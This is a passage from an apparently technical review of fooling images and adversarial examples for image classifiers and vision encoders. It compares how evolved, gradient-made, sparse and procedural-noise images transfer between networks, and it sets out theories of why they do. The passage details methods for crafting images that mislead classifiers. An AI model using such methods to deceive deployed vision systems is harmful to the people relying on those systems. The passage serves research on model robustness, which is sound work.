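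No comparable test exists on ImageNet, where the sparse images mostly failed to fool their source network. Five pixels are only about 0.01% of an ImageNet picture, and Kumano and colleagues could run only 500 rounds per image. But a much longer search, using ten pixels on a grey background, produced an image that scored 91% as a "centipede" on ResNet50.

### The role of max pooling

Kumano and colleagues attribute much of the weakness to max pooling, a step in many convolutional networks that keeps only the strongest response in each small region of the image. Pooling preserves the presence of a feature but discards its exact position. Five bright pixels can activate several feature detectors in an arrangement that no real object would produce, and pooling removes the information that later layers would need to detect how odd the arrangement is.

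To test this, the researchers trained two small convolutional networks on MNIST, identical except that one had max pooling. They evolved images with five altered pixels for each of the ten digits on black, grey and white backgrounds, and recorded the best score from ten attempts at each of the 30 combinations. The score reached at least 99% in 28 combinations with pooling and 13 without. On black backgrounds, both networks reached at least 99% for all ten digits, so the difference came entirely from the grey and white backgrounds. Max pooling makes the attack easier, but a network without it is still vulnerable.

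The experiment also included a capsule network, which is designed to preserve the spatial relations between features. No fooling image scored above 21% on it, but its average confidence on real digits was only 20%. Kumano and colleagues count the low scores as a degree of resistance, although the fooling images did about as well as real digits.

If several networks lose spatial information in the same way, they might share a weakness to the same scattered pixels. This would fit the transfer results, but Kumano and colleagues didn't compare transfer between networks with and without pooling. They also projected activity in the second-to-last layer of VGG16, the source network, onto two dimensions and found that sparse images lay close to photographs of their target class. We would expect some closeness, because the search had selected the images for a high score in that class and the score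 depends directly on this layer. The projection doesn't show where the same images would lie in another network.

### Evolved changes to photographs

Evolved noise has transferred much worse when researchers added it to photographs. In *Empirical Perturbation Analysis of Two Adversarial Attacks*, Chitic, Topal and Leprévost (2022) attacked ten ImageNet networks with an evolutionary algorithm that changes photographs imperceptibly, for example to make a network label an abacus as a banister. They kept 437 images that scored at least 99.9% for the target class on their source network and tested each on the other nine networks. None received the target label, compared with 5.4% for a gradient-based method. The evolved changes were white noise, much like the static from a direct encoding, and tripling their strength didn't make them transfer. This fits the idea that evolved pixel noise is specific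 to its source network, but it is weaker evidence than a test of fooling images would be. The photographs still showed a real object that the unseen networks recognised, and the algorithm could change each colour value by at most 8 steps out of 255 to override it. A fooling image has no such object, so a much weaker response shared between networks might be enough to decide its label. Topal, Chitic and Leprevost report in *One evolutionary algorithm deceives humans and ten convolutional neural networks* that an attack of this kind works against ten networks, but succeeding on many source networks doesn't show that the images transfer between them.

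## Structured and noisy images made by other methods

Without a transfer test of both encodings, the comparison has to rely on images made by other methods. Several groups have made structured and noisy images, usually with gradients instead of evolution, and tested them on networks that weren't used to make them. Each experiment changes something besides structure, which limits how well it can substitute for the missing test.

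### Plain and noisy starting images

In 2023, a team of researchers made unrecognisable images for four convolutional ImageNet networks: ResNet-50, Inception-v3, DenseNet-121 and VGG16. They started with an all-black image, an all-white image, uniform random noise (every value in a range is equally likely) or Gaussian random noise (most values lie near the average). For each of 1,000 target labels, a program changed the starting image in 300 small steps. At each step it used the gradient, which shows how a small change in each pixel value would affect the target's score. No pixel value could end up more than 32 brightness levels, out of 255, from its starting value.

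The program also carried part of the direction of earlier steps into each new step (momentum), often resized and padded the image at random before scoring it, and smoothed the gradient so that neighbouring pixels tended to change together. Researchers had developed all three techniques to make altered photographs transfer between networks.

The team made images using three of the networks combined and tested them on the fourth. The table shows how often the fourth network gave an image its intended label.

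| Starting image | ResNet-50 unseen | Inception-v3 unseen | DenseNet-121 unseen | VGG16 unseen | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 72.2% | 31.4% | 84.3% | 71.3% | 64.8% |
| Gaussian noise | 26.5% | 42.4% | 68.2% | 52.8% | 47.5% |
| White | 37.8% | 19.3% | 60.5% | 56.0% | 43.4% |
| Uniform noise | 5.2% | 8.6% | 16.6% | 2.3% | 8.2% |

For every start, at least 98.6% of the images fooled their source networks. Unlike the directly encoded images of 2015, the noisy images therefore fooled their source networks about as often as the others did, so the gap between 64.8% and 8.2% reflects a real difference in transfer.

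Although this seems to favour structure over noise, noise doesn't prevent transfer by itself. The Gaussian images are also noisy, and their average is slightly higher than that of the white ones.

The limit on the changes may explain why the two kinds of noise differ so much. If the uniform noise covered the full range of brightness, its values typically lay about 74 levels from their mean, more than twice the largest change the program could make. In that case, the unseen network had to detect a pattern in static that the search couldn't remove. Gaussian noise with a smaller spread would have left weaker static, but the team doesn't state the spread of either. An evolutionary search with a direct encoding has no such limit, because mutation can replace any value. The 8.2% is therefore better evidence about patterns buried in static than about static that a search has shaped freely.

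The team also made images on one network at a time. Transfer was lower, but black was again the best start on average.

| Source and unseen network | Black | Gaussian noise | White | Uniform noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 to Inception-v3 | 8.9% | 14.7% | 5.1% | 2.7% |
| ResNet-50 to DenseNet-121 | 66.5% | 61.1% | 27.6% | 20.8% |
| ResNet-50 to VGG16 | 50.7% | 34.2% | 37.5% | 1.8% |
| Inception-v3 to ResNet-50 | 4.5% | 0.6% | 2.2% | 0.4% |
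| Inception-v3 to DenseNet-121 | 3.1% | 3.0% | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| Inception-v3 to VGG16 | 2.5% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 0.7% |
| DenseNet-121 to ResNet-50 | 34.5% | 10.5% | 10.3% | 3.8% |
| DenseNet-121 to Inception-v3 | 7.0% | 8.7% | 4.0% | 3.8% |
| DenseNet-121 to VGG16 | 16.0% | 18.0% | 13.4% | 1.5% |
| VGG16 to ResNet-50 | 20.7% | 1.1% | 4.2% | 1.3% |
| VGG16 to Inception-v3 | 1.7% | 1.4% | 0.6% | 0.9% |
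| VGG16 to DenseNet-121 | 20.9% | 10.3% | 3.7% | 2.1% |
| Average | 19.8% | 13.8% | 9.3% | 3.5% |

Images from a black start transferred to or from Inception-v3 at an average rate of only 4.6%, compared with 34.9% among the other three networks. The team gives no reason. Image size may play a part, since Inception-v3 normally takes larger images than the other networks, and resizing blurs fine detail. With Inception-v3 as the unseen network, images from a Gaussian noise start also transferred better than those from a black start in three of the four tests, so the best starting image depends partly on the network used for testing.

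Finally, the team made images using all four networks together and sent them to Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service. They counted 63.4% of the images that started from black as successes, compared with 51.2% from white and 0.2% from uniform noise. The service returns up to ten labels from its own list of thousands, so the researchers had to decide which ones matched the target. They accepted "animal" for an image meant as a shark, a label that many other images could have received by chance. Some matches were more specific, such as "Hammer" with a confidence of 81%. The team doesn't report how often the labels would have matched a randomly chosen target, so the 63.4% is hard to interpret on its own. The difference between black and uniform noise is more convincing because the team applied the same rule to both.

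### Smooth images and a second test of evolved CPPNs

Wu and Fu (2019), in *Universal, transferable and targeted adversarial attacks*, compared images with and without fine detail. They made fooling images on VGG19, with "starfish" as the default target, and tested 100 images per method on four other networks and on Clarifai, another commercial service. The unconstrained method simply follows the gradient and produces fine-grained noise. The others suppress fine detail in different ways:

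- Random transformations: the program rotates, scales and shifts the image before each step, so the image can't depend on exact pixel positions.
- Fourier description: the program describes the image as a sum of waves and adjusts the waves instead of the pixels.
- CPPN with gradients: the program adjusts the weights of a CPPN by following the gradient.
- Evolved CPPN: the method of Nguyen and colleagues.

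| Method | Inception-v3 | ResNet-18 | ResNet-50 | DenseNet | Clarifai |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | 1% | 2% | 1% | 1% | 0% |
| Random transformations | 67% | 79% | 74% | 76% | 51% |
| Fourier description | 72% | 76% | 83% | 75% | 62% |
| Both of these | 78% | 81% | 78% | 83% | 67% |
| CPPN with gradients | 96% | 94% | 91% | 93% | 86% |
| Evolved CPPN | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the table supports the idea that smooth images transfer and fine noise doesn't. The last row contradicts it, because the evolved CPPN images succeeded only once in 500 tests, no better than the unconstrained noise. That result also disagrees with the 2015 test, in which AlexNet and GoogLeNet gave matching labels to 17–21% of the CPPN images evolved on the other network.

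Sampling error alone can't explain the disagreement. If the true rate were 19%, 100 independent images would almost never produce fewer than two successes. But the images may not have been independent. If all 100 were starfish from a few evolutionary runs, they may have shared a design that didn't transfer. The 2015 rates, by contrast, cover 1,000 classes.

A bigger problem is that Wu and Fu don't report how the evolved images scored on VGG19 or how long the search ran. If the images hardly fooled VGG19, there was little to transfer. The row is also hard to reconcile with Wu and Fu's description of low-frequency images in general as able to fool Clarifai. The result is a reason to doubt that evolved CPPN images transfer reliably, but Wu and Fu report too little detail for it to overturn the 2015 measurement.

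The high rates also need caution, because some of the images that transferred best may not have been fooling images. Wu and Fu borrowed the random transformations and the Fourier description from feature visualisation, a technique for showing people what a network responds to. An image made this way for "starfish" may look like a starfish, and Wu and Fu ran no test with people.

### Patterns controlled by four numbers

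Procedural noise, which graphics programmers use to generate textures such as marble or clouds, is closer to evolved CPPN images. A short formula computes the value of each pixel from its coordinates, so changing one parameter alters the whole pattern, as it does in a CPPN. *Procedural Noise Adversarial Examples for Black-Box Attacks on Deep Convolutional Networks* (Co, de Maupeou and Muñoz-González, 2018) tested two kinds of procedural noise on ImageNet networks.

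Their Perlin patterns use the formula

G(x, y) = sin(2πφ S(x, y)).

S is a smooth random landscape with hills and valleys. Two parameters set the width and height of the hills, and a third sets how many layers of finer hills the program adds. The fourth, φ, sets how many light and dark bands the sine produces across the landscape. Gabor patterns, which consist of many small patches of stripes, also have four parameters.

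Co and colleagues generated 1,000 Gabor patterns and 1,000 Perlin patterns with random parameters and added them to 5,000 photographs, changing each pixel value by at most 16 levels out of 255. As a control, they randomly moved every value up or down by the full 16 levels, which changes the photograph at least as much as any pattern does. Inception v3 misclassified 22.3% of the unaltered photographs. Its median error rate was 27.0% with the control, 49.1% with Gabor patterns and 57.7% with Perlin patterns.

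The same patterns disrupted different networks. The error rates they caused were correlated across five networks, with correlations of at least 0.80. The table shows one Perlin pattern.

| Share of wrong labels | VGG-19 | ResNet-50 | Inception v3 | Inception-ResNet v2 | Inception-ResNet v2 with adversarial training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs alone | 29.4% | 25.9% | 22.3% | 20.1% | 20.1% |
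| With the Perlin pattern | 86.7% | 77.4% | 73.2% | 58.2% | 45.9% |

(Adversarial training teaches a network with altered photographs to make it harder to fool.)

The Perlin patterns also affected object detection. Three quarters of them at least halved the accuracy score of YOLO v3, a network that locates objects in photographs.

This is good evidence that structured patterns affect many networks in ways that pixel noise of the same strength doesn't. But any wrong label counted as a success, whereas a fooling image transfers only if the unseen network gives it a particular label. For about 80% of the Perlin patterns, the most common wrong label appeared on at most a tenth of the photographs. "Brain coral", "maze" and "shower curtain" came up often, but most patterns seem to have hidden the object without consistently suggesting another.

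The random patterns also show that a shared effect doesn't require selection on a source network. To find strong patterns faster, Co and colleagues used Bayesian optimisation, a search that needs no gradients. After each trial, it updates a statistical model of how the four parameters affect the error rate and uses it to choose a promising next setting. Within 100 trials on Inception v3, it found Perlin patterns that caused errors on 70–73% of new photographs. The best of the 1,000 random patterns did as well, at 73.2%. The test of the optimised patterns used new photographs but the same network, so it didn't measure transfer.

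### Recent tests on convolutional networks and transformers

The networks in these experiments date from 2014 to 2018, so the transfer rates may not apply to current models. Two studies from 2026 include vision transformers, and both found little transfer between the transformers and other models.

In *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, Borji (2026) made unrecognisable images from photographs. The method follows the gradient to move each image at least a set distance from the original photograph while keeping the network's original label. At large distances the object becomes coloured noise, but the source network still labels it correctly. Borji then checked whether a second network also kept the label.

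On MNIST, the other network kept the label for 95–98% of the images. On CIFAR-10, VGG-11 kept the label for about half of the images from ResNet-18, while ResNet-18 kept it for 23% of those from VGG-11. With photographs from ten ImageNet classes, VGG-16 kept the label for 10–13% of the images from ResNet-152 at a distance of 30, 1% at 60 and none at 100. The distance is the square root of the summed squared changes, with pixel values between 0 and 1. Borji also cites a 2025 study by Nie and colleagues in which fewer than 5% of similar ImageNet images transferred.

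What remains of the photograph could explain even the low ImageNet rate. As a control, Borji added random noise of the same total strength to the same photographs. At a distance of 30, VGG-16 recognised 15.5% of these noisy controls, slightly more than the 12.5% for the gradient-made images. On CIFAR-10, by contrast, VGG-11 recognised 48.5% of the gradient-made images from ResNet-18 at the largest distance, but only 14.5% of the noisy controls. However, the gradient search may have caused this difference by sparing parts of the photograph that both networks use.

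A small vision transformer produced the most network-specific images on CIFAR-10. At the largest distance, other networks kept on average 15% of their normal accuracy on its images, compared with 41% for ResNet-18's images and 21% for VGG-11's. Borji also measured how well each image preserved the edges in the photograph, and this hardly correlated with transfer. Preserved edges are a different kind of structure from a CPPN's regular patterns, so this finding is only weak evidence against an advantage for CPPNs.

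*SPOOK* (Gupta, Pandya and colleagues, 2026) extended SPOOF's one-value-at-a-time search to vision encoders, which turn images into lists of numbers. Similar lists are supposed to mean similar content. The paper used two vision transformers: CLIP, which places images and captions in the same space, and DINOv3, which learns from images alone. The search now started from a white canvas and scored each image by its closeness to a target. An image succeeded if the encoder placed it closer to its own target than to 999 other targets.

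Changing fewer than 1% of the colour values was enough for 94.1% of the CLIP images and 85.8% of the DINOv3 images to succeed on their source encoder. In the transfer test, 0.6% of the CLIP images succeeded on DINOv3 and 0.2% of the DINOv3 images succeeded on CLIP. Even between two versions of CLIP that divide the picture into patches of different sizes, the rates were 1.1% and 0.4%. The chance rate is 0.1%, so the images transferred at most slightly better than chance. Mild JPEG compression or a small crop also made many of them fail on their source encoder, which suggests that they depended on exact pixel values and positions.

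This is the closest recent stand-in for evolved pixel images in its search method, which changes values independently and uses no gradients. It suggests that such images transfer poorly on transformers. But its pictures were nearly blank, whereas evolved pixel images look like static, and the researchers tested no patterned images for comparison. They also tried starting from dense random noise, which almost never succeeded even on the source encoder. The search could change each value only once and had time to try only a third of them, so most of the original noise remained, much as in the 2023 experiment.

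### Spatial frequency, free parameters and search method

A CPPN image differs from evolved static in at least three ways. It usually has less fine detail (high spatial frequency content). Its genome has far fewer free parameters. The two searches also mutated their genomes differently, although both used MAP-Elites.

Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019), in *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, separated frequency from the number of parameters. They used gradients to make small changes to photographs of 299 × 299 pixels, and restricted each change δ to certain frequencies:

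restricted δ = IDCT(mask × DCT(δ)).

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) describes the change to the image as a sum of waves, the mask sets some of the waves to zero, and the inverse transform (IDCT) turns the rest back into pixels. The masks kept either low, middle, high or randomly chosen frequencies, in equal numbers (18.3% of the total in one setting). Low frequencies always worked best, so it matters which parameters remain, and reducing their number doesn't help by itself.

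However, low-frequency changes transferred better than unrestricted ones only to networks with defences against adversarial examples. They gave no advantage between ordinary networks. When the change had to produce a chosen label, transfer to the defended networks still failed. Fooling images must produce a particular label and have mostly been tested on ordinary networks, so these results give little reason to expect low frequency alone to help them transfer. But the changes were small, and the search took at most ten steps. Wu and Fu's program could redraw the whole picture, which may be why smoothness made so much more difference there.

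Restricting the changes to low frequencies never helped on the small images of CIFAR-10. When the source network was defended, the restriction reduced the success rate on another defended network from 38.1% to 20.0%. Sharma and colleagues attribute this to the size of the images, because 32 × 32 pixels don't contain a rich range of frequencies. Low frequencies weren't consistently better for the procedural patterns either. On ordinary networks, Gabor patterns worked better with broad stripes, but Perlin patterns worked better with narrow bands.

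The Fourier images of Wu and Fu show that a method can improve transfer without reducing the number of parameters. An image has as many independent wave strengths as pixel values, yet these images transferred at rates of 72–83% to the four networks, compared with 1–2% for unconstrained noise. Changing to waves can't be the whole reason. Suppose the image is x = Fθ, where θ lists the wave strengths and F is a Fourier transform that preserves distances. If g is the gradient for the pixels and α the step size, a plain gradient step on θ changes the image by

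αFFᵀg = αg,

exactly as a step on the pixels would. If the program multiplies each wave by a weight w, however, that wave's contribution changes w² times as fast. Larger weights for broad waves would therefore favour smooth images without forbidding fine detail. Wu and Fu don't give the weights, but some preference of this kind probably explains the improvement.

The search method can matter as much as the image. The 2023 team also tried plain gradient ascent, without momentum, random resizing or smoothing. When the search started from Gaussian noise and used ResNet-50 as the source network, 3.1% of the images made this way transferred to DenseNet-121, compared with 61.1% for the full method. Part of the gain may come from lower-frequency changes to the image, since the full method smooths the gradient.

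The team's comparison of objectives is cleaner. Nearly all images fooled ResNet-50 whether the program maximised the target's confidence or its raw score before softmax, but those made with the raw score transferred better. When the program maximises the logarithm of the confidence p, the gradient with respect to the target's raw score is 1 − p, which falls to 0.01 at 99% confidence. When it maximises the raw score, the gradient stays at 1. An evolutionary search is less sensitive to this weakening because it accepts any improvement, however small. But its fitness is still confidence, which can rise when a change lowers the source network's scores for other classes without adding anything that another network associates with the target.

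The two CPPN methods of Wu and Fu differ most clearly in the search. Of the images made with gradients, 86–96% transferred, compared with 0–1% of the evolved images. The size of the CPPNs and the images' scores on VGG19 could also have differed between the methods, so the search may not explain the whole gap. Still, the gap is too large to treat the transfer of gradient-made CPPN images as evidence that evolved ones transfer.

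## Theories of why some fooling images transfer

A theory can explain why a network gives high scores to images far from any photograph without explaining why a second network gives those images the same labels. Two networks could both be confident about every such image and still disagree on all the labels.

### Confident labels far from the training data

The leading hypothesis of Nguyen and colleagues is that image classifiers can be fooled because they are discriminative models, which learn only p(y | x), the probability of a label y given an image x. Such a model divides the whole space of possible images into regions, one for each class, although the training photographs occupy only a tiny part of that space. Nothing in the training limits how far the starfish region extends beyond the photographs of starfish. An image deep inside that region, far from the boundary with any other class,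 can therefore score very highly as a starfish without resembling one.

A generative model also learns p(x), how probable the image itself is. In principle, it could give a fooling image a low p(x) and discount the label. Nguyen and colleagues couldn't test this because the generative models of the time didn't scale to ImageNet. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) reports that a generative network misclassified 97.5% of adversarial examples on MNIST. Learning p(x) therefore doesn't by itself prevent errors, but the test used altered digits and didn't check whether a low p(x) could have identified them.

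Goodfellow and colleagues also offer an account of how the scores get so high. Engineers build networks from parts that behave almost linearly, because such networks are easier to train. A linear score is a weighted sum of the pixel values. If we move every pixel value by ε in the direction that its weight favours, the score rises by

ε × m × n,

where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of pixel values. With ε = 0.1 and m = 0.01, the rise is 0.8 for the 784 values of an MNIST image and 197 for the 196,608 values of an evolved ImageNet image. (The contrast would be smaller in practice, since a classifier with more inputs usually has smaller weights.) An adversarial example has to keep ε small, but a fooling image can use the full range of every pixel.

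Goodfellow and colleagues tested this on images without any object by giving 10,000 images of Gaussian noise to several MNIST classifiers. They counted an error whenever any digit scored above 50%. A deep network made errors on 98.35% of the images, with an average confidence of 92.8%. A classifier with a single linear layer made errors on 59.8%. A radial basis function (RBF) network, whose scores fall with distance from a stored pattern, made no errors. We would expect this pattern if the high scores come from sums that keep growing as inputs move away from the data. However, about two thirds of the values in such noise lie outside the range of normal MNIST pixels, so the test shows how the classifiers behave on extreme inputs more than on pictures that a screen could display.

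A proof by Hein and colleagues, which Kumano and colleagues summarise, has the same limitation. It concerns networks built from rectified linear units, which replace negative values with zero. If we multiply all of an image's pixel values by larger and larger numbers, the network eventually behaves linearly, and its confidence in one class keeps rising. But real pixel values have a fixed range. The existence proofs for sparse fooling images avoid this problem by keeping every pixel within that range.

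Strict linearity seems to fail even close to photographs. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019), which maps the regions where a network is exactly linear, found that a photograph and its adversarial version lie in different regions. The network's behaviour also changed more often along the adversarial direction than along a random one. A looser version of the theory could still hold, since the slope may change only a little at each border. But a fooling image is much further from any photograph than an adversarial image is, so a linear approximation made at the photographs is even less reliable there.

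### Why agreement needs another explanation

Two networks can each divide the whole image space into regions but draw the boundaries differently. The training photographs determine the boundaries only in the parts of the space where photographs lie. Elsewhere, the same image could fall in one network's starfish region and another's velvet region.

Linearity alone also doesn't explain why the same image would fool two networks. An image optimised for a scorer with weights w₁ changes the score of a scorer with weights w₂ in proportion to the dot product w₁ · w₂. If the two sets of weights are unrelated, the terms in this product tend to cancel, as in the earlier five-pixel example. With 196,608 pixel values, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 1/443, so both scorers could be easy to fool, but hardly ever with the same image.

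Goodfellow and colleagues also suggest that neural networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same training data. They made adversarial examples on a deep MNIST network and gave them to a single-layer linear classifier and an RBF network. When the deep network and the linear classifier were both wrong, they chose the same digit 84.6% of the time. When the deep network and the RBF network were both wrong, they agreed 54.3% of the time. If wrong answers were spread evenly over the other nine digits, they would agree only 11% of the time.

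The high agreement with the linear classifier supports the hypothesis, but the altered digits still looked like digits, so two classifiers might both mistake a 4 for a 9 simply because 9 is the most similar alternative. A fooling image has no original digit that could lead classifiers to the same mistake. The hypothesis also depends on the training data to make the classifiers alike, because linearity alone wouldn't.

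### Features that several networks learn

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, develop the idea that the data cause the agreement. A feature f, in their terms, is any function that turns an image into a number, such as a measure of how furry the picture is. With two classes, y = +1 and y = −1, a feature is useful if it correlates with the class:

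average of y × f(x) ≥ ρ, for some ρ > 0.

It is robustly useful if the correlation survives the worst change δ that an attacker is allowed to make to each image:

average of the lowest value of y × f(x + δ) ≥ γ, for some γ > 0.

A non-robust feature helps a network classify ordinary photographs, but small, deliberately chosen changes to an image can make the feature misleading. People may be unable to see it, but training a network only for accuracy does not discourage the network from using it. Two networks trained on similar data would tend to learn similar non-robust features, so an image that exploits such a feature would fool both.

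To check that these features are real, the researchers slightly altered each training photograph so that a standard network gave it a different label, then relabelled the photograph with that new class. A fixed rule decided the new class, so all the dogs, for instance, might become cats. To a person, the whole training set now looked mislabelled. A new network trained only on these images labelled 43.7% of ordinary CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly, compared with 10% by chance and 95.3% after normal training. When the new classes were chosen at random, the figure was 63.3%. The slight alterations must therefore have contained patterns that also occur in real members of the new class.

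To connect this to transfer, Ilyas and colleagues trained five architectures on relabelled images made with a ResNet-50. The ResNet-50's adversarial examples most often fooled the architectures that had learned most from these images. The account predicts this pattern, though five architectures are a small sample. Ilyas and colleagues also cite Nakkiran, who deliberately constructed adversarial changes that don't transfer. A network trained on those changes didn't become a good classifier, so the changes seem to exploit something other than shared features. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have both kinds of cause.

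CPPN images fit the shared-feature account well, because many contain visible features of their target class that other networks could also have learned. When Nguyen and colleagues removed some copies of a repeated element from these images, the source network's confidence often fell slightly. They concluded that networks respond to small and medium-sized details more than to the overall structure of an object.

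But pixel noise could also transfer under this account. The alterations in the relabelling experiment were faint patterns that looked meaningless, yet they carried information that other architectures could use. Whether CPPN images transfer better depends on how often each search finds features that networks share rather than quirks of one network. Nobody seems to have applied the same test to evolved images, which would mean training a new network on them alone and testing it on photographs.

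### Accurate models that rely on different cues

Models trained on the same data don't necessarily learn the same features. In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) examined whether adversarial examples always transfer between two models that are both accurate and vulnerable. They found cases where the examples transfer and cases where they don't.

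In one experiment, researchers trained several models to tell handwritten 3s from 7s, then moved each image a fixed distance towards the average image of the other class. They designed this change from the data alone, without using a model. Accuracy fell from 98.2% to 39% for a linear model and from 99.3% to 51% for a quadratic one, which can also use products of pairs of pixels. A convolutional network's accuracy fell less, from 99.9% to 76%. A cue in the data can thus mislead quite different models.

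For the opposite case, the researchers changed the dataset. They gave two pixels at the centre of every image a positive or negative value. In a 3 the two values had opposite signs, and in a 7 they had the same sign:

| Digit | Possible signs of the two pixels | Sign of their product |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | + and −, or − and + | Negative |
| 7 | + and +, or − and − | Positive |

The quadratic model can use the product of the two pixels, which identifies the digit perfectly. The linear model can't, because neither pixel is informative by itself, so it has to rely on the digit's shape. Both models were still easy to fool. Ordinary adversarial changes to the digit fooled the linear model, and reversing the sign of the product fooled the quadratic one, but neither change transferred to the other model. On the original digits, more than 60% of adversarial examples had transferred between the two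 kinds of model.

The two models had the same training data and access to the same pixels, so whether they agree must depend on which cues each one uses. The artificial cue was planted for the experiment, which leaves open whether real datasets contain anything similar. The example shows that transfer can fail completely, but it doesn't show that this is common.

More typically, two networks seem to share some weaknesses but not all. Tramèr and colleagues also counted how many mutually perpendicular changes to the same digit could fool a network. For two fully connected networks, they found an average of 44 changes that fooled the source network, of which about 25 also fooled the second. For two convolutional networks, the averages were 15 and 2.

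### A model with two linear scorers

A small model shows how an encoding could affect transfer when two networks share only some of their weaknesses. The model is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Let two scorers, A and B, rate an image x for the same class:

score A = (s + p_A) · x  
score B = (s + p_B) · x

The vector s is the component they share. The private components p_A and p_B have the same length |p| and are perpendicular to s and to each other. Of all images of a given length, the one that scores highest on A points in the direction s + p_A. Take x = c(s + p_A), where c is a positive number. The gain over a blank image is

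on A: c(|s|² + |p|²)  
on B: c|s|²

because the private components contribute nothing to each other. The image therefore keeps the fraction |s|² / (|s|² + |p|²) of its gain when we move it from A to B.

An encoding limited to certain patterns captures only the part of each component that those patterns can express. Suppose these parts are still perpendicular, and that the encoding captures all of the shared component but little of the private one. The table gives the gains for the best image of length 1.

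| Encoding | Shared component, squared length | Private component, squared length | Gain on A | Gain on B | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted patterns | 9 | 1 | 3.2 | 2.8 | 90% |
| Free pixels | 9 | 81 | 9.5 | 0.9 | 10% |

Letting the search set each pixel freely triples the score on network A but cuts the score on network B to a third. A search with more freedom can therefore produce images that fool its source network more effectively but other networks less effectively.

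The percentages in the last column are not transfer rates. Suppose both images are strong enough to gain 10 on A, so that the restricted image gains 9 on B and the free-pixel image gains 1. With only two classes, even a gain of 1 could be enough to keep the label. With 1,000 classes, the label's score has to exceed the scores of 999 other classes. If those scores vary randomly on B with a standard deviation of 1, the highest will typically be about 3.2, so the restricted image would nearly always keep its label and the free-pixel image almost never would.

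The result depends on the encoding's patterns overlapping the shared component more than the private one. If the restricted encoding captures a fraction a of the shared component's squared length and a fraction b of the private component's, its images keep more of their gain than free pixels do only when a is larger than b. If a equals b, the restriction makes no difference, however few parameters the encoding has. The result would reverse if the important shared cues were fine textures that the encoding couldn't produce. For example, an encoding that captured 1 of the 9 shared units and 19 of the 81 private ones would keep only 5% of its gain, half the share that free pixels keep.

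There is some reason to think the assumption holds for smooth patterns. When gradient descent trains a linear classifier, each step adds multiples of the training images to the weights. Photographs vary mainly in broad areas of light and colour, so the data largely determine the weights for such patterns. The weights for fine, irregular detail change less and stay closer to their random starting values, which differ from one network to the next. But deep networks aren't linear, and weight decay, a common training technique, shrinks the leftover random weights. The experimental results on smoothness are also mixed, since low-frequency changes to photographs gave no advantage in transfer between ordinary networks. And a CPPN can draw sharp edges and narrow stripes, so its images need not be smooth.

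### Comparing the accounts with the transfer results

Top-1 matches fell from about 64% between two networks with the same architecture to about 19% between AlexNet and GoogLeNet. The region account can't explain this fall because it doesn't predict where any network will place its boundaries. The idea that all networks resemble one linear classifier fits badly, since it doesn't explain why architecture would matter so much. The fall makes more sense if architecture influences which cues a network learns. In the two-scorer model, this would mean that two AlexNets have a larger shared component than an AlexNet and a GoogLeNet.

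However, the shared-feature account could fit almost any transfer rate after the fact, because one can assume that the networks share more or fewer features. Testing it requires a separate measure of what they share. The experiment with five architectures provided such a measure for adversarial examples, but there is no equivalent for fooling images.

Recent work on other kinds of model also suggests that transfer depends on what the two networks have in common. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that, between detectors of manipulated images, a shared backbone (the main network inside the detector) mattered more for one attack, while shared pretraining and training data mattered more for another. Two networks may therefore be similar in the ways that matter for one attack but not in the ways that matter for another, and the same could be true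 for fooling images made with the two encodings. *Understanding Adversarial Transfer* (2025) found that attacks on the internal representations of language models transferred between fine-tuned versions of one model, whose representations were closely aligned.

Sparse fooling images transferred between CIFAR-10 networks at rates from 9% to 46%. This is a problem for any theory in which only smooth or regular patterns transfer, because five isolated pixels are neither. If the backgrounds don't explain all of these successes, the networks must share some responses to single pixels. *SparseFool* (2018) found that sparse changes to ImageNet photographs also transferred between architectures, though only to some extent.

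The model may also explain why images transferred better in one direction than the other. If the networks' private components differ in size, the fraction of the gain that an image keeps depends only on the source network's private component. With a shared component of squared length 9, images keep 75% of their gain if the source's private component has squared length 3, and 25% if it has squared length 27. The second source is also easier to fool, because the best image of length 1 gains 6.0 on it and 3.5 on the first. This matches the CIFAR-10 results, in which images from the hardest network to fool transferred best and images from the easiest transferred worst. Three networks are too few to establish the pattern, and the plain backgrounds complicate it.

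ViT-B/16 was much easier to fool with pixel noise than ResNet-50. Gupta and colleagues explain this with a version of the region account, which addresses why fooling images exist but not whether they transfer. The two-scorer model also suggests a prediction about transfer. The component the two networks share can't easily explain why one is so much easier to fool, so the difference would have to come mostly from a larger private component in ViT-B/16. Noise evolved on ViT-B/16 should then transfer poorly to ResNet-50, and noise evolved on ResNet-50 should transfer better to ViT-B/16.

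Unrecognisable images from vision transformers transferred poorly in the 2026 experiments, which is consistent with this, though those experiments used other methods and mostly other networks. The source scores don't rule out that ViT-B/16 responds to the same patterns as ResNet-50 but converts them into higher confidence, in which case its noise images could transfer well.

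## Human observers as an unseen evaluator

People can also serve as an unseen evaluator, because no evolutionary search has queried anyone's visual system. If people tend to choose the network's label for a fooling image, the image probably contains something that both respond to. Full transfer isn't possible, because an image that people readily recognise no longer counts as a fooling image, so the experiments look for partial agreement, usually by asking people to choose from a short list of labels.

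### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told online participants about a machine that names what it sees in pictures and sometimes gives surprising answers. They usually asked the participants to guess the machine's answer. The pictures were 48 CPPN images and 8 directly encoded ones, all from the 2015 study. The researchers recruited 200 new people for each experiment and kept 161 to 185 after excluding those who quit early or answered too fast.

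The participants saw the CPPN images one at a time. In the easiest version, they chose between the machine's label and a wrong label drawn at random from those of the other 47 images. In a harder version, the wrong label was AlexNet's second choice, such as "pretzel" for a golden blob that it had labelled "bagel". Two more groups chose from all 48 labels. One guessed the machine's answer, and the other answered the question "What is this?"

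The task was reversed for the static images. Participants saw all eight at once, with a label such as "robin" and five photographs of robins, and picked the image that fitted best.

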